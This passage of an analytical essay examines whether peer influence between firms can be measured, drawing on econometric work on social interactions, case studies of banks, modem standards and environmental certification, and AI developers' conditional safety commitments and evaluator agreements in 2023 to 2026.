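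One leader can count for more than everyone else together. Suppose five firms each give 60% of their attention to the sixth and divide the rest equally among themselves. If the leader adopts, each follower gains $40,000 by adopting even if no other follower does, so all five follow. The leader loses $320,000 until they do and gains $280,000 afterwards, so it needs either patience or good reason to expect them. (Which firm is worth persuading is a question for the discussion of pushes.)

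High adoption then depends on the leader alone. If the leader drops the standard, the followers see only 40% weighted adoption. Each would lose $80,000 by keeping the standard, so they drop it too. If circumstances vary randomly as in the running example, a leader whose five followers have all adopted has a 6% chance of dropping out in any round. When all six firms count equally, the chance that full adoption falls to three firms or fewer in one round is 0.3%.

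## Can peer influence between firms be measured?

Every calculation so far has taken the strength of peer influence as given. In a real industry, researchers have to infer it from which firms adopted a standard and when. Firms usually adopt more often when their rivals do, but firms in the same industry also share customers, insurers and regulators, so they would often adopt together even if none of them cared what the others did.

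### A shared cause can look like imitation

Suppose firms work in many separate regional markets and ignore each other. In half of the markets, the main insurer gives a discount to firms that follow a safety standard, and 80% of firms follow it. In the other half, there is no discount, and only 20% of firms follow the standard. A researcher who doesn't know about the discount picks a firm at random, along with one of its local rivals. If the rival has adopted the standard, the probability that the firm has too is 68%. If the rival hasn't, the probability is 32%. The researcher could mistake this difference for strong imitation, when it comes entirely from the discount.

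Fitting Brock and Durlauf's equation to these markets makes the mistake worse. If the researcher assumes that the private net benefit h is the same everywhere, the model can produce 20% adoption in some markets and 80% in others only if both are equilibria. Setting h = 0 and m = 0.6 in m = tanh(βh + βJm) gives βJ = 1.16, which is above the threshold of 1, so the researcher would report two stable levels of adoption and might recommend a temporary campaign in the markets at 20%. Adoption there would rise during the campaign and fall back to 20% when it ended.

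If large groups of firms have settled at different adoption levels, whatever the exact percentages, and the researcher assumes that the groups are otherwise identical, the model has to attribute the gap to peer influence above the threshold. The data have then hardly tested whether adoption has two stable levels, because that result comes from the assumption.

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the general difficulty the *reflection problem*. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) explains the name. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Watching for longer doesn't help, because telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of optics.

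Manski distinguishes three reasons why members of a group behave alike. With an *endogenous effect*, a firm is more likely to adopt because its rivals have adopted. With a *contextual effect*, the firm responds to what its rivals are like. For example, a supplier that competes mainly with hospital specialists may face fussier customers, whether or not those specialists hold a certificate. *Correlated effects* arise because the firms are similar or face the same conditions, such as the insurer's discount.

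Only endogenous effects create feedback. If a payment persuades ten firms to adopt, an endogenous effect leads other firms to adopt because those ten did, and their adoption leads still more to follow. With only the other two effects, the payment adds just those ten adopters. Even a perfect measurement of the endogenous effect would be too broad for the models here, because it would include learning from rivals, which the definition of peer influence excludes.

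### Why more data may not help

Manski's best-known result concerns choices of an amount, such as how many weeks to spend testing a product before release. Suppose a firm's testing time is the sum of three terms: λ times the industry's average testing time, c times the number of compliance staff the firm employs, and d times the average number that firms in its industry employ. Here λ is the endogenous effect and d is the contextual one. Averaging over the industry and substituting the result back gives

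testing time = c × own staff + [(λc + d) / (1 - λ)] × average staff.

A researcher with data on many industries can estimate c and the number in square brackets, but cannot use that number to find λ and d separately. Suppose both estimates equal 1. Then λ = 0.5 and d = 0 fit the data exactly as well as λ = 0 and d = 1. The difference matters for policy because if a rule directly caused every firm to add one week of testing, the average would rise by two weeks in the first case and by one in the second.

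Peer influence is hard to measure because average testing time and average staff always move together. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that this happens only in models where people respond to a single group, and that the problem goes away if they also respond to other groups. Suppose, for example, that firm A watches B and B watches C, but A does not watch C. If C wins a customer that insists on a certificate and A then becomes more likely to adopt the standard, the influence must have travelled through B, provided that C's new customer has no other connection with A.

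That argument requires the researcher to know who watches whom. Manski (1991), in the working-paper version of the same article, proved that researchers cannot learn this from data on behaviour. His example is pupils' achievement, but it also applies to firms that differ in size and country. A researcher who assumes that each firm watches rivals of its own size in its own country will find the data consistent with pure imitation, in which size has no effect of its own. If another researcher assumes that firms watch everyone in their country, and that size and country also affect a firm directly, the same data are consistent with no imitation at all.

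Manski lists two other kinds of evidence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, and people's own statements about why they act. Schelling's unnamed hockey player supplied the second kind. A survey could ask each firm how many of its rivals would have to adopt the standard before it would join them. The answers would give the whole curve of resulting adoption against expected adoption. But firms may not know what they would do, or may prefer not to admit it.

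### What a yes-or-no choice adds

Brock and Durlauf show that the reflection problem is less severe when the choice is yes or no. An adoption share cannot exceed 100%, so it does not rise in proportion to the characteristics that drive it. For example, if βJ = 0.8 and an industry characteristic raises the private term βh in equal steps from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, equilibrium adoption rises from 50% to 79%, 88% and 93%. Peer influence therefore adds about six times as much to a firm's gain at the first step as at the third. A contextual effect proportional to the characteristic would add the same amount at each step, so a researcher can distinguish the two by the shape of the response.

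The method's reliability depends on the assumption about shape. A characteristic whose own effect fades as it grows could produce a similar curve without any peer influence. And if all the industries in the data have adoption shares near 50%, the curve is almost straight, so its shape provides little evidence about peer influence.

Unobserved differences between groups are a bigger problem. Brock and Durlauf's 2001 result requires that everything affecting a whole group depends on variables the researcher has recorded, and the insurer's discount in the example above would violate that condition. With data from several years, a researcher can remove any hidden difference that stays constant by comparing each group with itself over time. But Volpe points out that this works only if the strength of influence also stays constant. The comparison also doesn't remove the effect of a discount introduced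 partway through the period.

In later work, Brock and Durlauf suggested looking for reversals, in which the group with stronger private reasons to adopt adopts less. If hospital suppliers have 10% adoption and advertising firms have 85%, a second equilibrium becomes a serious possibility. An unobserved difference between the groups could still explain the figures, but it would have to outweigh all the differences the researcher can observe.

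Volpe uses another method, which places no restriction on hidden group differences. He compares different types of people in the same group, such as boys and girls with the same teacher, so whatever the teacher contributes to both cancels out. For firms, this could mean comparing large and small developers that answer to the same regulator. However, the method recovers only the differences between interaction effects. If small developers' response to large ones were found to be 0.4 stronger than large developers' response to each other, the two effects could be 0.4 and 0, or 1.4 and 1.0. The number of equilibria depends on the sizes of the effects themselves, which remain unknown. Nobody seems to have used the method yet on firms choosing a safety standard.

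### Small groups bring two more problems

In Brock and Durlauf's model, firms respond to the adoption they expect, but researchers observe only actual adoption. Volpe shows that substituting one for the other biases the usual estimates, however many groups the data contain. In a market of ten firms with an expected share of 50%, chance alone gives the observed share a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If expected shares have a standard deviation of only 10 points across markets, most of the variation in observed shares is noise, and a simple linear estimate of peer influence would shrink to 29% of its true size. Volpe proposes splitting each group at random into two halves and using the average in one half as an instrument for the average in the other, since the chance variation in the two halves is unrelated.

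Shared shocks usually raise estimates of peer influence and this kind of noise lowers them, so a moderate estimate may just reflect two large errors that offset each other.

Firms in a small group may respond to what their rivals actually do. In that case there is no noise of this kind, but the same firms may have several possible outcomes. In 82% of pairs drawn at random from the running example, with permanent differences between firms, joint adoption and joint refusal are both equilibria. In another 7%, joint adoption is the only equilibrium. The same peer influence is therefore consistent with joint adoption in anywhere from 7% to 89% of pairs, depending on what the firms do when both outcomes are possible.

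Adriaan Soetevent and Peter Kooreman (2007), in *A Discrete-Choice Model with Social Interactions*, estimated a model of this sort for small groups. They used simulation to count the equilibria for each group and treated each as equally likely. That assumption would put joint adoption in the example at 48%. Manski's general advice would be to report the full range of peer influence consistent with the data under any rule for choosing between equilibria. The range might be uncomfortably wide, but a single figure would depend on an unchecked assumption.

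Soetevent and Kooreman's data came from teenagers in almost 500 school classes at 70 schools. In their basic model, influence among classmates was strong for truancy and weaker for smoking and for owning a mobile phone or moped. When they allowed each school to have its own unobserved characteristics, only the influence on truancy among pupils of the same sex remained statistically significant. The other effects may still be real, because this model leaves much less variation to estimate them from. But anyone who reports strong peer influence without such a control hasn't ruled out the most obvious alternative, that peers behave alike because of something else they share.

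### Banks and electronic payments

The most thorough study of firms concerns the automated clearing house, or ACH, an American system that replaces paper cheques for payments such as wages and utility bills. A bank can send an ACH payment only if the receiving bank has joined too, so each bank that joins makes the system more useful to the others. Gowrisankaran and Stavins (2002), in *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, looked for this network externality in three ways. They tested whether adoption clustered among neighbouring banks, whether banks were more likely to adopt in concentrated markets or beside larger competitors, and whether local banks responded when small branches of large, distant banks began to offer ACH.

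Gowrisankaran and Stavins used banks headquartered in other states to separate peer influence from local shocks. Such a bank decides whether to adopt automated clearing house (ACH) payments for its whole business, so conditions in one small town hardly affect its choice. If local banks adopt after its branch does, a local shock is an unlikely explanation. They concluded that the network externalities were "moderately large".

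*Quantifying equilibrium network externalities in the ACH banking industry* (Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran, 2006) measures the effect with a full model of banks and their customers. Within each market, a bank decides whether to offer automated clearing house (ACH) payments, and then its customers decide whether to use them. The working-paper version (Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran, 2003) has the most detailed figures. It covers 878 local banks in 456 isolated markets, such as the island of Nantucket, over eleven quarters from 1995 to 1997.

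The model separates banks' reluctance to use ACH from customers'. If using ACH cost customers nothing, every payment between two member banks would go through it. With 79% of banks in the system, all equally large, that would be about 63% of payments (0.79²). The estimated share was 8.3%, so customers were the main obstacle. Removing the average customer's fixed cost would have raised the share to 33%, whereas removing the average bank's would have left it at 8.3%.

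Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran also let markets settle at the best or the worst of their equilibria. They then calculated what would happen if every market were at one or the other:

| | Banks offering ACH | Customers using ACH | Payments made by ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All markets at the worst equilibrium | 79.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| All markets at the best equilibrium | 79.5% | 24.5% | 8.3% |

The two equilibria in the working paper differ by a fifth of a percentage point, so there is in effect one. The paper estimates, with a small standard error, that 39% of markets were at the better equilibrium, but that number therefore means very little.

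More than half of the market observations have a single local bank, which has no local rival to coordinate with. But these markets contain only about 30% of the bank observations, so excluding them could widen the gap to only about 0.3 points. The model also doesn't seem to understate how much banks moved together, since it predicts a correlation of 0.30 between the adoption decisions of banks in the same market, and the actual correlation was 0.08.

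In the estimates for customers, a customer's gain from using ACH rises by at most 0.556 as the share of other customers using it goes from none to all. The random part of the gain has a standard deviation of 1.814 in the same units, so K/σ is at most 0.31, far below the 2.21 required for two stable levels under a logistic distribution. If adoption by others rose by ten percentage points, a customer's own probability of adopting would rise by at most 1.4 points. Lasting differences between the customers of different banks would increase σ and lower the ratio further.

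There is no equivalent figure for banks, because what a bank gains from others' adoption depends on its own size and on how many of its customers use ACH. Outside banks are one likely reason local banks did not get stuck at low adoption. The average market with one local bank also had branches of about three outside banks. Nearly nine in ten of these outside banks used ACH whatever the local bank did, so local banks rarely faced a market in which nobody had adopted it.

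Even with a single equilibrium, the externality reduced ACH payments, which would have been about 16% higher if customers had taken account of the benefit to each other. A permanent subsidy could therefore be worthwhile in such an industry.

The published version, from 2006, changed the model and the estimation method. It allowed for payments that the recipient accepts passively, such as wages, and for local shocks that vary over time. Customers' fixed costs were still the main obstacle, but the new version found that larger subsidies to banks, along with moderate ones to customers, could raise welfare significantly. In the working paper, subsidies to banks had achieved almost nothing. The more detailed conclusions evidently depend on how the model treats each side of a payment. Both versions also assume that adoption by others can only help, so neither could have shown that banks' decisions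 were substitutes.

### When firms avoid what their rivals choose

Internet providers faced such a choice in 1997, when two incompatible types of 56K modem came on the market, one following the X2 standard and the other K56flex. Customers got the full speed only if their provider's equipment matched their modem, so the case looks like a typical coordination problem. People in the industry expected one standard to win.

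Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, found the opposite in local markets. Providers were less likely to adopt the standard that more of their competitors had adopted. A provider that chose the less popular standard had fewer rivals for the customers whose modems used it. The split ended only after the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, agreed on a common standard, V.90, in 1998.

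If four providers in a town each chose a standard by tossing a coin, they would split two and two 38% of the time and all agree 13% of the time. More unanimous towns than that would suggest that providers match each other, and more even splits would suggest that they avoid each other's choice. A hidden local preference for one standard would produce extra unanimity, so it cannot explain the avoidance found here. Shared causes like this usually cast doubt on estimates of peer influence, but in this case they would only have made the estimate of avoidance too low.

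The providers' decisions were substitutes, so peer influence was negative. But they were choosing *which* standard to follow, whereas the models in earlier sections concern *whether* to follow one. The result is most relevant where two safety certificates compete. Developers might then choose different certificates to stand out, which could leave each with too few followers for customers to learn what it means.

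### Environmental certificates

ISO 14001 is the closest precedent for a certified AI standard. It is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, published in 1996, and auditors certify firms against it much as they do for ISO/IEC 42001. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) studied its spread across 108 countries over seven years. Exporting was linked to more certified sites in a country only when the countries that bought its exports had widely adopted the standard.

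This fits the idea that customers ask their suppliers for the certification they have themselves, in which case buyers would be influencing sellers. If the influence runs only in that direction, it cannot produce two stable levels of adoption, by Volpe's result for one-way influence. It would produce them only if the suppliers' certificates in turn made certification more attractive to the buyers or to other suppliers.

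In *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification*, Paulo Albuquerque, Bart Bronnenberg and Charles Corbett (2007) compared several channels of influence using nine years of data from 56 countries. They found that trade and geography best explained the spread of ISO 9000, the older family of quality management standards, while geography and cultural similarity best explained the spread of ISO 14000, the environmental family that includes ISO 14001. The two studies used different samples and methods, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they differ on whom adopters were watching, which Manski said such data cannot settle. Neighbouring and culturally similar countries also tend to have similar environmental laws and to change them at similar times.

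K/σ can't be calculated from either study, because both count certificates by country. Knowing that a country's total rises with its neighbours' totals isn't enough to work out how close individual firms were to being indifferent between adopting and not adopting.

### Joining without improving

Even a good estimate of peer influence on adoption may not measure peer influence on safety. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

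Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical firms, using data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

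This comparison may mislead because members may have differed from other firms to begin with, and might have done even worse outside the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) follows plants from 1988 to 2001 and tries to account for firms choosing whether to take part. It estimates that plants owned by participating firms emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms, which is a worse result for the programme than the original study found.

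Joining the programme and practising carefully were separate choices, each with its own costs and peer influence. The industry's shared reputation gave chemical firms a reason to want all their rivals in the programme, and perhaps to join themselves, but much less reason to spend money on changes that nobody would inspect. A researcher who estimated K from membership lists could find a high value, and a push based on that estimate could raise membership to 90% without reducing emissions. The adoption share η is a useful measure of safety only if someone checks what adopters do.

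### How strong is the influence?

None of these estimates for firms or their customers exceeds the threshold for two stable levels. The modem study implies a negative value of K, and the payment study implies a K/σ of at most 0.31 for customers. The running example assumes 3.31, more than ten times as much. The ISO 14001 and Responsible Care studies provide no value for K or K/σ.

The gap is a reason to doubt the running example as a forecast, but two industries are a small sample, and neither was choosing a safety standard. A developer that is the only one without a certificate might lose a large contract, whereas a customer who is the only one still paying bills by cheque loses little.

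A convincing estimate for a safety standard would start with an event that made some firms adopt for reasons unrelated to the other firms, as the decisions of distant headquarters did for the banks. One such event might be a foreign law that binds only the developers selling in that country. If adoption in the industry is near the steepest part of the curve, and a rise of ten percentage points among the firms bound by the law leads directly to a rise of more than ten points among comparable firms that are not bound by it, peer influence is above the threshold. The comparison has to use only the first response, because later rounds of imitation can make the total larger than the original change even when influence is well below the threshold.

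## What do AI companies' own decisions show about peer influence?

Some AI companies have policies that describe how their rivals' behaviour affects their own safety measures. According to Manski, people's statements about why they act are among the few kinds of evidence that can separate imitation from a shared cause, so these policies are a better place to start than adoption dates. But a company can easily write such a statement and revise it later.

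### Conditions about rivals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capabilities. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. The May 2025 version still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

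Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's policy had always allowed it to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. At first it could do so only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also do so if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

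Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

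Four revisions followed in five months. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Its appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains three promises that depend on rivals.

The table compares Anthropic's conditions with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025).

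| Policy | Situation among rivals | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rival will soon have a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic has one or soon will | Delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
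| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their protection, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly |
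| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the same catastrophe possible | Need not stop development, because its model does not "uniquely" enable the catastrophe |

Only some of these conditions concern rivals' safety. Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead depends on how far behind its rivals are, regardless of how careful they are. Meta's condition depends on what other tools can do. The promise to copy a better safeguard probably reflects learning, because the rival has shown that the safeguard works and is affordable. The definition of peer influence excludes learning.

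The remaining evidence all points to positive peer influence. Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have clauses that let them do less if rivals are careless.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's old and new conditions would usually lead to the same decision if everyone knew exactly what every developer was doing. Under the old one, it kept its safeguards unless some rival lacked them. Under the new one, it adopts strong safeguards if every rival has them. A single rival without them therefore releases Anthropic from either condition.

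When the facts were unclear, Anthropic used to keep its safeguards. Now it needs "strong evidence" about all the relevant rivals before the promise applies. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from starting high and coming down to starting low and going up.

In an industry with two stable levels of adoption, the outcome can depend on where firms start. If six developers all use the old kind of condition and begin with strong safeguards, none has a reason to lower them. If they all use the new kind and begin without strong safeguards, each waits for the other five to adopt them. In Granovetter's terms, every firm then has a threshold of five, so full adoption could last once reached but could never start by itself.

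### What the conditions imply about the size of peer influence

Taken at face value, Anthropic's policy implies a lower limit on peer influence. Anthropic won't commit to the strongest safeguards alone but promises to adopt them if all relevant rivals do. This suggests that it expects to lose by adopting them alone but would gain if those rivals adopted them too. In the notation used earlier, H_i - P is negative and H_i + K - P is positive, so K is larger than the loss from adopting alone.

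This also counts against a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm would stay out even if it knew that its rivals had adopted. (A company close behind might see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. If so, one developer's caution would make another less cautious.)

Whether a large industry has two stable levels depends on K/σ, and one company's policy isn't enough to estimate σ, which measures how much companies differ. For a handful of companies, though, the policies could show whether there are two stable levels without any estimate of σ. If each of six developers would lose by adopting alone but gain by adopting when the other five had, then no adoption and full adoption are both equilibria. In the running example, 54% of random groups of six meet both conditions. Credible statements from six frontier developers about whether they would adopt in each case would show whether they are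 such a group.

The existing statements fall short of that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote only that they *may* respond to careless rivals, and a company that never intended to pay for expensive safeguards would also have reason to blame its competitors.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also attributed the change to tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold and to a political climate hostile to regulation. According to a RAND report it quoted, one security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That obstacle would remain even if rival companies were careful.

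Anthropic still promises to maintain some cheaper safeguards whatever its rivals do. It activated these protections against the theft and misuse of its models, known as ASL-3, in May 2025 and said that the cost had been reasonable. The same company can therefore adopt one standard unconditionally and another conditionally, so no single value of K or of willingness to pay applies to "AI safety" as a whole.

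### When other developers are already dangerous

Anthropic can also take rivals into account in the report it publishes every three to six months on the risks of its models. It may justify going ahead partly by *marginal risk*, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already impose. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must describe what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

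If developers judge safeguards by how much they reduce the total risk, each has more reason to adopt them when others have, though the effect can be small. Suppose any one of six developers could cause the same catastrophe, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so unless it adopts strong safeguards, which reduce its chance to zero. If the other five have adopted, the sixth cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points by adopting too. If none of the five has, it cuts the chance by only 3.9 points, because another developer may cause the catastrophe anyway. The difference is much larger when each developer's chance without safeguards is 20%: the sixth cuts the total risk by 20 points if the others have adopted, but by only 6.6 if none has.

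So at moderate risks, most of the peer influence in Anthropic's argument must come from the other half, Anthropic's fear of losing its position.

### Can a developer tell what its rivals are doing?

Anthropic's promises about being in the lead and about careful rivals apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

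*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a securities filing of 10 November 2026, said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In documentation dated a day earlier, it said that its newest model had probably not crossed the threshold. Whether the promises now apply therefore depends on how soon the expected models arrive, and the filing gave no date for them.

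The nonprofit evaluator METR had more access than any rival does. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

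A rival with a policy like Anthropic's would struggle to get strong evidence from what remains public. Competition makes developers want to know what the others are doing, but it also gives them a reason to hide their own work. An evaluator working inside several companies could report whether each one's safeguards were strong without publishing the details.

A condition that *every* rival must satisfy is hard to meet, even with perfect information. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five have them is only 59%. But the promise covers only rivals that have a highly capable model or soon will, and if there is just one such rival, the chance is 90%.

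### What Anthropic did without waiting

Anthropic's actions late in 2026 were less conditional than its policy, because they didn't depend on a rival acting first. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company described the delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

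Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may have thought the work justified the delay whatever its rivals did, or its lead may have been large enough to absorb it. The delay became public less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so a reputation for care may also have been unusually valuable.

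In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a longer pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. OpenAI took a different view that week, saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A firm that will delay for six weeks by itself but wants partners for an open-ended pause is choosing an amount of delay. Durlauf's comparison showed that peer influence on an amount can multiply everyone's caution without creating a second equilibrium. If Anthropic's rivals responded with short delays, that would be evidence of peer influence but not of a tipping share.

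### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

The longest sequence of adoptions is of the safety frameworks themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Anthropic says its policy encouraged them. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026, and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

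Governments were also asking companies for safety frameworks during this period. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of that month, and xAI released a draft.

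If developers had mainly been copying each other, publication should have sped up gradually as the number of frameworks grew. Bunching just before a deadline fits the common cause better. The deadline explains when companies published, but each may have agreed to it in Seoul partly because the others did. A joint promise is one way to make the concerted switch that Schelling had in mind. The switch was incomplete. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, 12 (60%) published frameworks.

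Companies did copy the contents of earlier frameworks. Once Anthropic had shown how to tie safeguards to capability thresholds, later companies had a template and could write their own frameworks with less work. Almost all of that help comes from the first one or two adopters, because a twelfth template saves the next company very little work. It would raise adoption from zero but wouldn't produce the steep middle section of the curve that two stable levels require.

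The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic says the principles in its policy helped inform later laws in California, New York and the European Union. If governments learn what to ask of every company from the first adopter, then that adopter has influenced its rivals through government pressure, the common cause. An analyst who subtracted the effect of that pressure would miss this influence. But it happens only once, so a fifth or sixth adopter can't repeat it.

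Version 3.0 created a chance to observe whether peer influence can also weaken commitments. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. If they did so in 2026, while expected regulation was getting stricter, a common cause would be a poor explanation, because regulation should have pushed them toward stronger commitments.

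### The European code of practice

The European Union published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code spells out duties in the AI Act that are mandatory and began to apply on 2 August. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply.

Developers announced their decisions within about three weeks. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral said almost immediately that they would sign. Meta refused on 18 July, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it thought went beyond the Act. Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign, and Google did so on 30 July. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories on 1 August had about two dozen names.

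The order of events gives little evidence that the companies imitated each other. Meta refused to sign after two well-known developers had agreed to, and Anthropic and Google signed after Meta refused. All of them faced the same legal deadline, which by itself would have led companies to sign at around the same time.

The differences between companies are more informative. All of them saw the same law and nearly the same earlier signatures, so Meta's refusal must have come mostly from its own circumstances or its reading of the law. In the model, this suggests a wide spread σ, which makes two stable levels less likely. One refusal is not enough to estimate σ, but a study of only the signatories would have left out this evidence.

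### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

The fastest sequence took about two months. On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). On 29 September, six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In mid-October, six METR staff received access like that of employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

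OpenAI appears to have imitated Anthropic. It acted second, used a similar and fairly unusual arrangement, and chose one of the same evaluators. But the two companies' practices differ slightly. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

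The White House is another possible influence on OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI could have been responding to the government, to Anthropic, or to the growing public warnings that preceded both. One detail suggests Anthropic had some influence. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals within days, well before the accord. But praising a proposal is much easier than carrying it out. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

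The accord provides almost no evidence of who influenced whom, because the companies signed it together. Each may have been willing to sign only if the others did, as in an assurance game, or each may have preferred not to refuse the White House.

One company following another is weak evidence of peer influence. Suppose that in a period of public alarm, a developer has a 30% chance of admitting evaluators within two months if it ignores its rivals and a 60% chance if they strongly influence it. If the two cases started out equally likely, seeing OpenAI follow would raise the probability of strong influence to 67%. But the accord had six companies, and if the other four had not followed within those two months, the probability would drop to 18%. Reports of a "race to the top" usually focus on the firms that joined it, so they tend to exaggerate peer influence.

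### The hiring channel

Amodei says many recruits tell Anthropic that they chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says that once a few have, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He reports similar effects among customers and in the media.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to show they fit Anthropic's culture have a reason to praise its practices. The companies they rejected may therefore overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

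A second difficulty is that competition for staff can spread a practice without making firms' decisions complements. Suppose 60 engineers care about a practice. If none of six companies has it, the engineers spread evenly across all six. Once at least one company adopts it, they join only companies that have it.

| Companies that already have the practice | Engineers gained by adopting it |
|---|---|
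| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 |

The first company to adopt the practice gains the most and each later one gains less, so the decisions are substitutes. If the practice costs each company as much as eight engineers are worth, all six adopt it, and there is no stable low level of adoption. If it costs as much as 25 engineers are worth, only two adopt it. In both cases, an outside observer would see one company adopt the practice and a second follow.

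If companies influence each other by learning from one another, cheap safety practices would spread more easily than expensive ones. Companies need to learn only once that recruits care about a practice. But if recruits came to see the practice as normal and to distrust any company without it, their demands would grow with the number of adopters.

### Certification among companies that use AI

For the larger group of firms that build AI into their products and operations, one record of adoption is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025, and Microsoft in March 2025 for its 365 Copilot assistant. All three sell AI services to other businesses, which often want independent assurance about their suppliers.

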